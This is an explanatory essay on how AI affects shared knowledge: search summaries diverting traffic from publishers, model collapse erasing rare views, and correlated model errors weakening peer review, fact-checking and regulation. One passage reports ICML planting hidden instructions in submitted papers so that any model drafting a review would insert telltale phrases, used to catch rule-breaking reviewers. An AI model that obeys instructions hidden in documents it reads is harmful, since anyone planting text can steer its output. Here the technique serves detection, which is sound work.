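Publishers pay people to find things out, and many depend on visitors from search engines. Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed 68,879 searches from March 2025, using browsing records that 900 US adults agreed to share. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

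The comparison may exaggerate the effect because Google doesn't show summaries at random. They appear more often for questions, and someone who only wants to know how long to boil an egg might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

A newer experiment avoids this problem. PPC Land describes a randomized trial of 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When summaries appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. People did not rate their experience as any better. This is good evidence that the summaries themselves divert readers, at least on desktop.

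The effect on a single site can be much smaller. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington estimate that AI Overviews cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes that measure and argues more generally that people who still click through are more interested in what they find.

Some publishers have already cut back. Bauer Media Group announced that it would close its German digital subsidiary in September 2026, cutting 160 jobs, and named AI Overviews as one of three pressures. Overfishing.org, a noncommercial reference site, shut down after 21 years. However, PPC Land also reports that health and education sites, not news sites, had the sharpest declines in advertising opportunities. Many health sites mostly restate what doctors and researchers have published, so society might lose some of them without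 losing any original observations. It would lose more if a local paper stopped sending reporters to court. None of these studies measures how many hearings reporters attended or how many documents they obtained before and after the AI summaries arrived.

### Payments, private channels and science

AI companies pay for some of the knowledge they use. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta that take large amounts of its content. According to PPC Land, the discussion site Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. If visitors stopped coming, licensing at that level would replace less than a tenth of the advertising income.

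Payments also go to a site's owner and usually not to the people who write for it. A license fee can keep Stack Overflow's servers running, but it gives experts no new reason to answer questions there. A fee would do more to support new writing at a newspaper, which can spend the money on reporters' wages.

Some knowledge has moved out of public view without disappearing. Stack Overflow sells companies a private version of its service, and Techzine quotes the company as saying that 20,000 organizations use it. *Coding Alone?* offers broader evidence from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. It found that the link between people's output and their participation in public discussion had weakened, even among the same people over time. Exchanges with new contacts and across project boundaries declined too, but less than others. The study could not determine whether the missing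 discussion had moved to other channels.

A private record can preserve an observation as well as a public one, but outsiders can't use it to check a belief. If a hundred companies each find the same flaw in a widely used program and record it only internally, each may think it is the only one affected. Eva Hansen-Melander and her colleagues were in this position when they counted 46 chromosomes and kept the result to themselves.

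Science may be an exception to the decline if AI helps researchers test more ideas. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% in 2024. Only 27% thought they had enough training, and 22% of those in the United States expected AI to improve the quality of their work. These figures don't show whether researchers learn more by using AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science.

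A laboratory can test more ideas even as its backlog of untested ones grows, so a growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean that error correction is weakening. Suppose a laboratory used to have 20 ideas a year and test 18 of them, and with AI it has 40 and tests 25. Its backlog now grows by 15 a year instead of 2. Counting the experiments that real laboratories complete would show whether they are following this pattern.

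The result of an experiment doesn't come from AI, even if AI suggested the hypothesis. A laboratory therefore adds independent evidence when it uses AI to run more experiments, but not when it uses AI to write more papers about the same data.

### Which losses people could undo

Traffic is probably the easiest loss to reverse. The randomized trial suggests that many clicks would return if Google stopped showing summaries, at least from people who hadn't switched to chatbots altogether. Publishers may also be able to keep readers by staying current. In Villa's sample, the most recently updated tenth of English articles lost about 7% of their views and the most neglected tenth lost 34%. (Editors may simply prefer to update subjects that people still look up.)

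A willing foundation or government could replace lost funding within a year or two. But funding restores the work quickly only if the people who did it are still available. If a newspaper closes and its court reporter becomes a press officer, a new owner can fill the job in a month, but the replacement may need years to learn which clerks return calls and which lawyers exaggerate.

The history of Stack Overflow suggests that expert communities can form surprisingly fast. It opened to the public in September 2008, received 44,923 questions in January 2010 and passed a million a year in 2011. A successor could also start with the old site's roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But in 2008 programmers had few better places to ask questions, and many people already knew enough to answer them. If AI continues to give faster answers, a new site would struggle to attract questions.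 If the experts have retired and nobody has trained replacements, rebuilding the community could take a generation.

Software knowledge that goes unrecorded is also relatively easy to recover. In ten years, someone who wants to know why a program failed in version 3 can install version 3 and run it again. AI agents can do this too, and Slashdot reports that Stack Overflow has begun testing a site where agents share and check solutions. The largest measured decline in public contributions is therefore in knowledge that people or machines could mostly recreate.

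Observations of passing events cannot be made later. If nobody counts the birds in a marsh in spring 2026, no later survey can determine how many there were. The same problem arises when no reporter attends a council meeting or a doctor doesn't record a patient's early symptoms. Minutes, phone videos or witnesses' memories sometimes fill part of the gap, but they may come from the people whose account needs checking. A missing observation could turn a soft lock-in into a hard one if it was the only way to test a belief. The studies of clicks, posts and pageviews don't show whether people are making fewer of these observations because of AI.

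## Loss of minority views when models train on AI-written text

A recorded view can still disappear from the answers most people see. AI models learn from samples of text, and a rare view is easy to miss in a sample. A model that has missed a view can't pass it on to a later model that trains only on its output. Researchers disagree about how far this degradation, known as model collapse, will go, but they mostly agree that rare content disappears first.

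### Why rare content goes first

Suppose 1% of the texts in a huge library say that a town's bridge is unsafe, and a developer trains a model on 100 texts drawn at random. Each text has a 0.99 chance of not mentioning the danger, so the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Suppose each model reproduces the mix of views in its training data exactly, and each later model trains only on 100 texts written by the one before it. If the first sample missed the danger, no later model will mention it. A share of zero is an absorbing state, so the view can return only if somebody adds original text.

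A view that survives the first sample can still disappear later. The share of a view that starts at 1% stays at 1% on average, because gains in some generations balance losses in others, but once the view falls to zero it can't return. The chance that it has vanished is 53% by the second sample and more than 80% by the tenth. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show that this process ends with a single surviving view, and that each view's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. Even a view held by 30% of people would therefore have a 70% chance of eventually dying out.

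Real training sets are much larger than 100 texts. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 statements of the 1% view and would almost never miss it entirely. The number of statements therefore matters more than the share. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text. In the bridge example, with a very large training set, a claim that appears 10 times has even odds of lasting about 27 generations, and one that appears 1,000 times, about 2,900. Chance alone is therefore a real threat to views recorded in only a few texts, such as a village's local history, but hardly threatens a view that millions of people have written about.

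Something similar happens to opinions that lie on a scale, such as how much the town should spend on its bridge. Suppose these opinions follow a bell curve. Each model estimates the curve's mean and variance from 100 samples, and the next model trains on 100 samples from the estimated curve. The variance estimates are right on average, but their errors compound. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, it ends up at 75% of where it started.

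Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. With 100 samples per generation, the standard deviation typically falls to about 60% of its original value after 100 generations. About one person in 44 originally held an opinion at least two standard deviations above the mean. If the mean hadn't moved, only about one in 2,200 of the model's outputs would be that far above it.

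### The first experiments and the reply

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of them, trained a fresh copy on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. Later models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. They produced more text that the original model would have given a high probability, along with errors the original would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

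The damage was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need lasting access to text that no model wrote. They call the defects in the models "irreversible" in their abstract, but this applies to a line of models that never receives such text again.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training data, later models became steadily worse. When the output was added to everything that came before, later models performed as well as the first or better. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment compared older and newer AI text.)

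They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times as large as after one. If datasets accumulate, each new one is a smaller part of the total, and the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. After ten generations it is at most 1.55 times the first error, and it never exceeds about 1.64 times. A large supply of synthetic data can't substitute for the original data. If all the data is synthetic, the error still grows without limit, although more slowly.

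A low average error can hide the loss of minority views. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a model on accumulated data to generate pictures of faces. The model still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Accumulation can also dilute a rare view. Suppose 100 of 10,000 human texts state it, and ten generations of models each add 10,000 texts that don't. The 100 texts remain, but their share falls from 1% to 0.09%.

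### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. These include any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment with images of faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues described the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

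Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic forms of model collapse unlikely because developers keep old data, add new data and improve their filtering each time. In the simplest sampling model, the expected time until only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) of available text, they calculate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. In the same sampling model, however, a claim that appears only 10 times would probably disappear within a few dozen generations.

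Schaeffer and coauthors accept that rare data will be lost and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. This concession is somewhat more credible because Schaeffer also helped lead the research on accumulation and so had little reason to exaggerate the problem. That role also means their reassurance about average error is not fully independent of the earlier work.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that an average over many possible training histories is a poor guide to the one that happens. With a bell curve, for example, the variance stays constant on average even though it falls to zero in almost every individual history. A society also has only one history, so the probability that it loses a particular view seems more useful than the view's average share across possible histories.

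### Where the question stands in 2026

By 2026, researchers had moved from asking whether collapse is inevitable to asking what prevents it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained and the size of the training set. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies a network of models that learn from one another. According to the paper, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if everything it learns traces back to stable sources. It collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from a model that has no stable source.

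In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured the loss of rare words directly. Le trained a very simple language model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and counted how many of the less common words in the first model's training text remained 12 generations later.

| Training text for each generation | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
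| 10% fresh text from the book | 49% |
| 30% fresh text | 75% |
| 50% fresh text | 86% |
| All past training text kept | 100% |
| Only output that closely resembles human text | 2% |

A calculation based on random sampling alone predicted the results in the first four rows almost exactly, so the bridge example describes nearly everything that happened with this model. The larger OPT-125m did better, with 59% of the rare words still in its training data after ten generations without fresh text, compared with the 33% that sampling alone predicted. Each generation started again from Meta's original weights, which probably supplied words that the copied text had lost.

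The last row of the table is the most worrying for minority views. Developers filter synthetic text to remove mistakes, but a filter that favors typical text also removes unusual text that is correct. For OPT-125m, keeping the half of the output with the highest probability under the model left 5% of the rare words, while keeping a random half left 57%. Favoring rare words instead also preserved the errors around them.

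Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, found the same danger when the people choosing data have an incomplete picture of what is normal. A hospital that judges synthetic records by comparing them with its own patients, for example, may discard accurate records of a disease it has never treated. Combining reference information from several institutions, without sharing their raw data, reduced this loss.

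All of Le's models are tiny by current standards, and real training mixes old, new and synthetic text in proportions that developers rarely publish. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but that a high enough proportion of real data keeps models stable. It is still unclear how many rare views, if any, the largest models have lost in this way.

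### Narrowing in a single generation

A model's answers can narrow even if people wrote every word of its training text. Suppose a base model gives a majority answer 80% of the time and a minority answer 20% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. People who rate its answers tend to prefer the majority one, and preference training multiplies the odds by 10, to 40 to 1. The minority answer now appears only 2.4% of the time. If the trained model is then set to always give its most probable answer, users will never see the minority one unless they ask for it.

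This loss is easier to undo than the loss of a view from the training data. The base model still contains the minority answer, so the developer can change the preference training, and users who suspect there is another answer may be able to get it by asking what critics think. Schaeffer and colleagues think researchers should pay more attention to this kind of narrowing, because it is already happening. They cite, among other studies, one by Murthy and colleagues, which found that alignment training makes models' concepts less diverse.

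In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024), two early language models repeatedly listed twenty languages. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. The models did this by default, without being told to leave out sign languages. A user who wanted a few examples would have no reason to complain, but the omission matters more if millions of people get their examples from the same model. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that a few widely used models could determine which subjects the public thinks about, though it does not consider uniform output a problem in itself.

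### How varied the answers are

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement so far of the variety of claims in AI answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompt wordings for each topic, and broke the answers into about 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated how many different claims each model effectively makes. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and the other three 1% of the time each, it scores only about 1.2.

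Every model scored lower than a Google search. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 per topic, while up to 40 pages of search results averaged at least 3,110. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, or, put the other way, GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, mistakenly gives 18.7% for the second comparison.)

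Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more, which concentrates their answers on fewer claims. Letting a model draw on retrieved web pages raised its score by about 70% on average, but topics from the United States gained more than those from many other countries, probably because the pages came from a search made in the US. The researchers also compared the models' answers with English and local-language Wikipedia for eight countries. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none.

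The benefit of retrieval also depends on who wrote the pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a model's answers collapse when it wrote the documents it retrieves. This loop doesn't require retraining, so it could develop much faster than one that does.

Variety has nevertheless increased in most model families over the past three years, with some of the largest gains in recent models. If training on AI text were already causing severe collapse, we would expect variety to have fallen. But the study covered only topics with reasonably thorough English Wikipedia articles, which Wright and colleagues acknowledge excluded obscure subjects, where losses should appear first. The measure also counts false claims, so a model could raise its score by making things up. And few people read 40 pages of search results, so the gap between what a typical searcher and a typical chatbot user learn may be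 smaller than the scores suggest, or even reversed.

### When the full range costs more

People can still look beyond an AI model's answer, and Peterson models when they would make the effort. Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and useful. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term for a total loss of shared knowledge.

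In the model, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution with long tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to take a sample from the whole distribution, take a cheaper AI sample from its middle, or do nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so samples from the tails become more valuable when the tails are neglected. People use earlier rounds to estimate what a sample will be worth.

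Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap is 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they are 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the last two gaps as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first. The second ratio seems to be a mistake, because 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

These results depend on two assumptions about AI. The first is a 20% discount for using it, which is modest when a chatbot can answer in seconds a question that might take a day in an archive. The second is that AI never returns anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the center, which excludes at least 40% of what there is to know. If AI covers two standard deviations on either side, the damage is minimal. Peterson assumes this narrowness rather than deriving it from how models work, so the simulation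 shows the possible effects of discounted, narrow answers but doesn't measure how narrow real answers are.

People can partly prevent the collapse if they learn quickly that samples from the full range of knowledge are worth more than AI output. The danger is greatest when each new generation mistakes existing public knowledge for all there is to know, and so searches only within the limits of the last. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses at most the tails that AI leaves out, and the loss does not keep growing. Peterson suggests that the "generations" could also be steps in a chain of AI systems, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on an AI-edited encyclopedia. The narrowing might then take days.

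Le reaches a related conclusion with a model in which people either do their own research at a cost or ask an AI for free, and what they write trains the next AI. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and researching it costs 0.3. People switch to the AI until it is right only 70% of the time, which leaves them no better off than before it existed. But if they can check the AI's answer for 0.05, and do their own research only when that answer is wrong, their average benefit rises to 0.93. Le's result assumes that everyone has the same costs. When costs differ, people with the highest research costs benefit from the AI even without checking.

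### Recovering a lost view

The most direct remedy is to go back to text written before AI models were widely used. Shumailov and colleagues think such text will become more valuable, and Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading developers have already collected it. But if only those developers hold copies, outsiders can't check what a new model has lost, so public archives matter too.

The archives need reliable dates. If developers know that a page existed in 2015, they can rule out ChatGPT as its author without detection software. Dates also help to distinguish lost views from outdated facts. Le trained models on the home cities of 2,000 fictional people, some of whom moved between model generations. When 40% moved each time and 30% of the training text was fresh, models that started from their predecessors' weights gave an outdated city for 21% of the people. Training on an undated archive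 could cause the same error.

An archive is also limited by what people chose to save. Peterson mentions Basilides, an early religious teacher whose views survive only in the writings of people who denounced them and sometimes described them inaccurately. A model trained on those writings could describe Basilides' views but might repeat his critics' mistakes.

Old archives don't contain views formed later, so newer text needs records of where it came from. Shumailov and colleagues propose that developers share information about what their models have written, but they say it is unclear how anyone could track AI text at scale. Detection software such as *SynthSentry* (2026) looks for signs of AI text in unlabeled collections, but even a perfect detector would not be enough. *RAG Collapse* gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best movies and then writes an article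 about them unaided. A detector would correctly report that a person wrote the article, although its substance came from the model. It would be more useful to know what a claim is based on, such as an inspection of a bridge or another person's account.

Having several developers could also help, because a view that one model loses might survive in another. If ten developers each drew a separate sample of 100 texts, the chance that all ten would miss a view found in 1% of texts would be about 1 in 23,000. If they all trained on the same 100 texts, the chance would be 37%.

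A view is easier to restore if some people still hold it. They can explain what an old text meant, answer objections its author never heard and write new texts for later models to learn from. In Le's experiments, fresh text halted the loss of rare words even when it was only a tenth of the training data. But the number of people writing publicly may be falling, and those with unusual views may be among the hardest to replace.

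Restoring a minority view also requires someone with a reason to look for it. In the earlier example of dilution, a developer could bring the rare view back to about 1% of the training text by counting each of its 100 texts eleven times, but only if they knew the view existed and thought it worth restoring.

Developers could look for losses without deciding in advance which views are valuable by drawing rare claims at random from an old archive and testing whether each new model can still state them and the reasons for them. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes a related early warning that uses one generation of a model to forecast the chance that later ones will lose most of a rare category. A warning at that stage would come while the original texts still existed and perhaps while some of their writers were still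 alive.

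## Fact-checkers, peer reviewers and regulators that rely on the same models

A mistake in an AI model does less harm if somebody catches it. Scientific journals ask peer reviewers, researchers in the same field, to look for faults in a paper before publication. Fact-checkers check public claims, and regulators check products such as medicines. Many of these people now use AI models themselves, so a mistake in a popular model could get past several of them at once.

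### How three checks can become one

Suppose three people check the same reports and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error only 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three instead repeat the verdict of one AI model that also misses 10%, they all miss the same 100 errors in 1,000. Each checker misses 10% in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

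If the three checkers follow the model on the same half of the cases and judge the other half themselves, they miss 10% of the first half and 0.1% of the second, or about 5% overall. Adding a hundred more checkers who used the model on the same cases would not bring that below 5%. If each checker instead tossed a coin to decide when to use the model, they would miss only about 1.7%, because at least one of them would usually judge the case without it. People probably turn to AI for the same long and technical cases, so 5% seems the better estimate.

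When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, a single failure can harm them all, much as one disease can destroy all the crops in a region that plants only one kind. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that, without any such failure, firms can still make worse hires overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment.

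Two fact-checkers can each become more accurate by switching to the same AI model, yet miss more errors between them. Suppose a person misses 20% of errors and the model misses 10%. Two people working independently would together miss 4%. If both switched to the model, they would miss the same 10%. One person and the model would together miss 2%, provided their errors were independent.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the harm from monoculture in one model of a hiring market and concludes that it poses no grave risk to overall welfare there. Shared mistakes probably do less harm in hiring than in checking, because somebody else fills the job when every firm overlooks a good applicant, but nothing makes up for an error that every checker overlooks.

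### How often models are wrong together

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them can help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

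Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers would tempt anybody. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for whether the models came from the same company. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so models less accurate than the grader received inflated scores. It also marked correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

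A standard formula treats n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

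Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of these shared errors may only mean that models consistently read ambiguous sentences differently from most people. People's errors on the same items also overlap, but less, with an equivalent figure of 5.8.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well newer models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On average, models from different companies shared about as much error as three Google models did.

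| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Google models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

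A more independent panel can be less accurate. On the dataset in the last three rows, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the panel of eleven. On a second dataset, where those three models were individually right only 71% of the time, their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the panel of eleven. Weak but independent judges may help most on questions that strong models often get wrong.

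Studies of other tasks found similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human range comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

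### AI in peer review

The best-documented case is peer review at machine-learning conferences. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the system produced all of these reviews in under a day for less than $1 a paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, so they served as an additional check.

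Elsewhere, reviewers have used AI on their own initiative. ICLR, another large conference, received 76,139 reviews for 2026. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. That number depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and its rival classified only 5%, but both found signs of AI in more than half. The practice extends beyond computer science. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI generated about 12% of reviews at the journal Nature Communications in 2025.

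Bans have only partly worked. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML prohibited some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging. The organizers hid instructions in the papers reviewed under the ban, telling a model to insert two telltale phrases into any review it wrote. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke the rules and that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers.

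Many more violations probably went undetected. In an anonymous survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a way that policy forbade.

The same researchers ran a randomized experiment on papers whose authors had accepted either policy, moving 1,686 to the ban and leaving 15,191 under the looser policy. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were almost identical. This suggests that the choice of policy had little effect on overall leniency, but reviewers could accept the same share of papers while making more of the same mistakes as each other.

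The published figures allow a crude test of that possibility. When a conference averages several reviewers' scores, independent mistakes partly cancel but shared ones don't, so more shared error should spread the papers' average scores further apart. The standard deviation of those averages was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the looser policy, which gives no sign of more shared error. The test is weak because the policies changed behavior only moderately. Pangram's detector classified 59% of reviews of the papers moved to the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for the others.

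Reviewers who share a model might also favor papers that a model wrote. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites evidence that language models rate AI-written papers above human-written ones. But it also cites Sharma, Joachims and Dean's study of real reviews, in which AI-assisted reviews seemed lenient toward AI-assisted papers until the researchers accounted for the papers' quality.

Shared judgment can also block a correction. An author rejected by one journal can normally try another, but if many journals came to rely on similar models, an unusual but correct paper could fail at all of them for the same bad reason. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar situation with job applicants and up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen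 AI model, about 20% got none. Shared error explains only part of the gap, because some of those applicants would have been a poor fit for the job on any reasonable view.

### Fact-checkers and regulators

Fact-checkers use AI to find claims as well as to judge them. Full Fact, a British charity, supplies other fact-checking organizations with software that monitors news and social media for claims worth checking. This saves small newsrooms a lot of reading. But if twenty organizations relied on the same software, all twenty could miss a false claim that it didn't flag, even if each would have judged the claim correctly.

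The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, for tasks such as summarizing reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. The following month, employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes cited studies that did not exist. A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up, but a side effect missing from a summary is much harder to notice, because the reviewer would have to read the reports that the summary was meant to replace. If the drug's manufacturer had used a similar model to prepare its application, the manufacturer and the FDA might overlook the same warning sign.

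Neither example shows how often AI has caused several checkers to make the same mistake. To find out, researchers would need to compare the checkers' decisions case by case, as Hossain and colleagues did with models.

### What AI catches and what it misses

AI checkers also find errors that people miss, and human reviewers miss more than the arithmetic above assumes. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. If three independent people each missed 90% of errors, together they would miss 73%. A single AI model that missed 30% would be much better, even if every reviewer used it.

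Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers and tested how many of them different AI systems would find. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% when given a one-sentence request for a referee report. A conference that chose the wrong model could therefore miss most of the errors that a better one would catch.

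Systems caught some errors much more often when they had outside evidence. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, retrieves the papers an author cites and compares them with what the author wrote. It found 46.7% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. Claude found 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics without tools and 91% when it could run code and look things up. A computed sum is an independent source because its result doesn't depend on what the model expected.

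King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the most favorable case for AI. They compared AI reviews of 124 papers with reviews by well-paid experts whose work former journal editors considered exceptionally good. The AI reviews scored better on every measure, with about a third the rate of incorrect claims. The main judge was also an AI model, chosen from a different company to avoid shared lineage with the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that models from different companies are less independent than one would hope, but former editors also compared a sample of the reviews and preferred the AI ones. The study compared individual reviews and did not measure the collective effect of switching to AI. Its results are therefore compatible with the monoculture argument, whose premise is that the algorithm is better than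 each person it replaces.

AI does much worse when the answer depends entirely on the reviewer's judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. From these scores, they built 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched that researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. The remaining models did no better than chance.

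Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The 77% measures only agreement among experts, not whether the proposals led to good research. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used little computation and couldn't search the web, so both might do better with more time. But hurried reviewers work under similar conditions and may be the most likely to accept a model's opinion.

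### Shared error and institutional capture

A checker with independent judgment can still fail through institutional capture, which happens when it depends on the company it is supposed to check. It may need the company's money, tools, permission to publish or access to a product. Unlike with shared error, where nobody notices the problem, somebody at a captured checker may notice it but be unable or unwilling to say so.

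Suppose three independent evaluators each find 90% of the dangerous faults in a new AI model. Together they find 99.9%. But suppose the developer also controls access to the model, and the evaluators' contracts let it block publication. If it blocks the reports on half the faults, the public learns about only half. Adding more evaluators under the same contract would not help. They would need a right to publish, or access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

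When the FDA uses a language model to review medicines, the main risk is shared error, because the model's developer doesn't usually make the medicine. Capture would become a risk if the FDA had to judge the developer's own medical software and couldn't do its work without the developer's tools.

Some fact-checkers have already depended on funding from the company whose platforms they checked. Meta paid outside organizations to check posts on its platforms, and in January 2025 it announced that it would end the program in the United States. The organizations may have judged every post honestly, but Meta could stop the checks whenever it liked.

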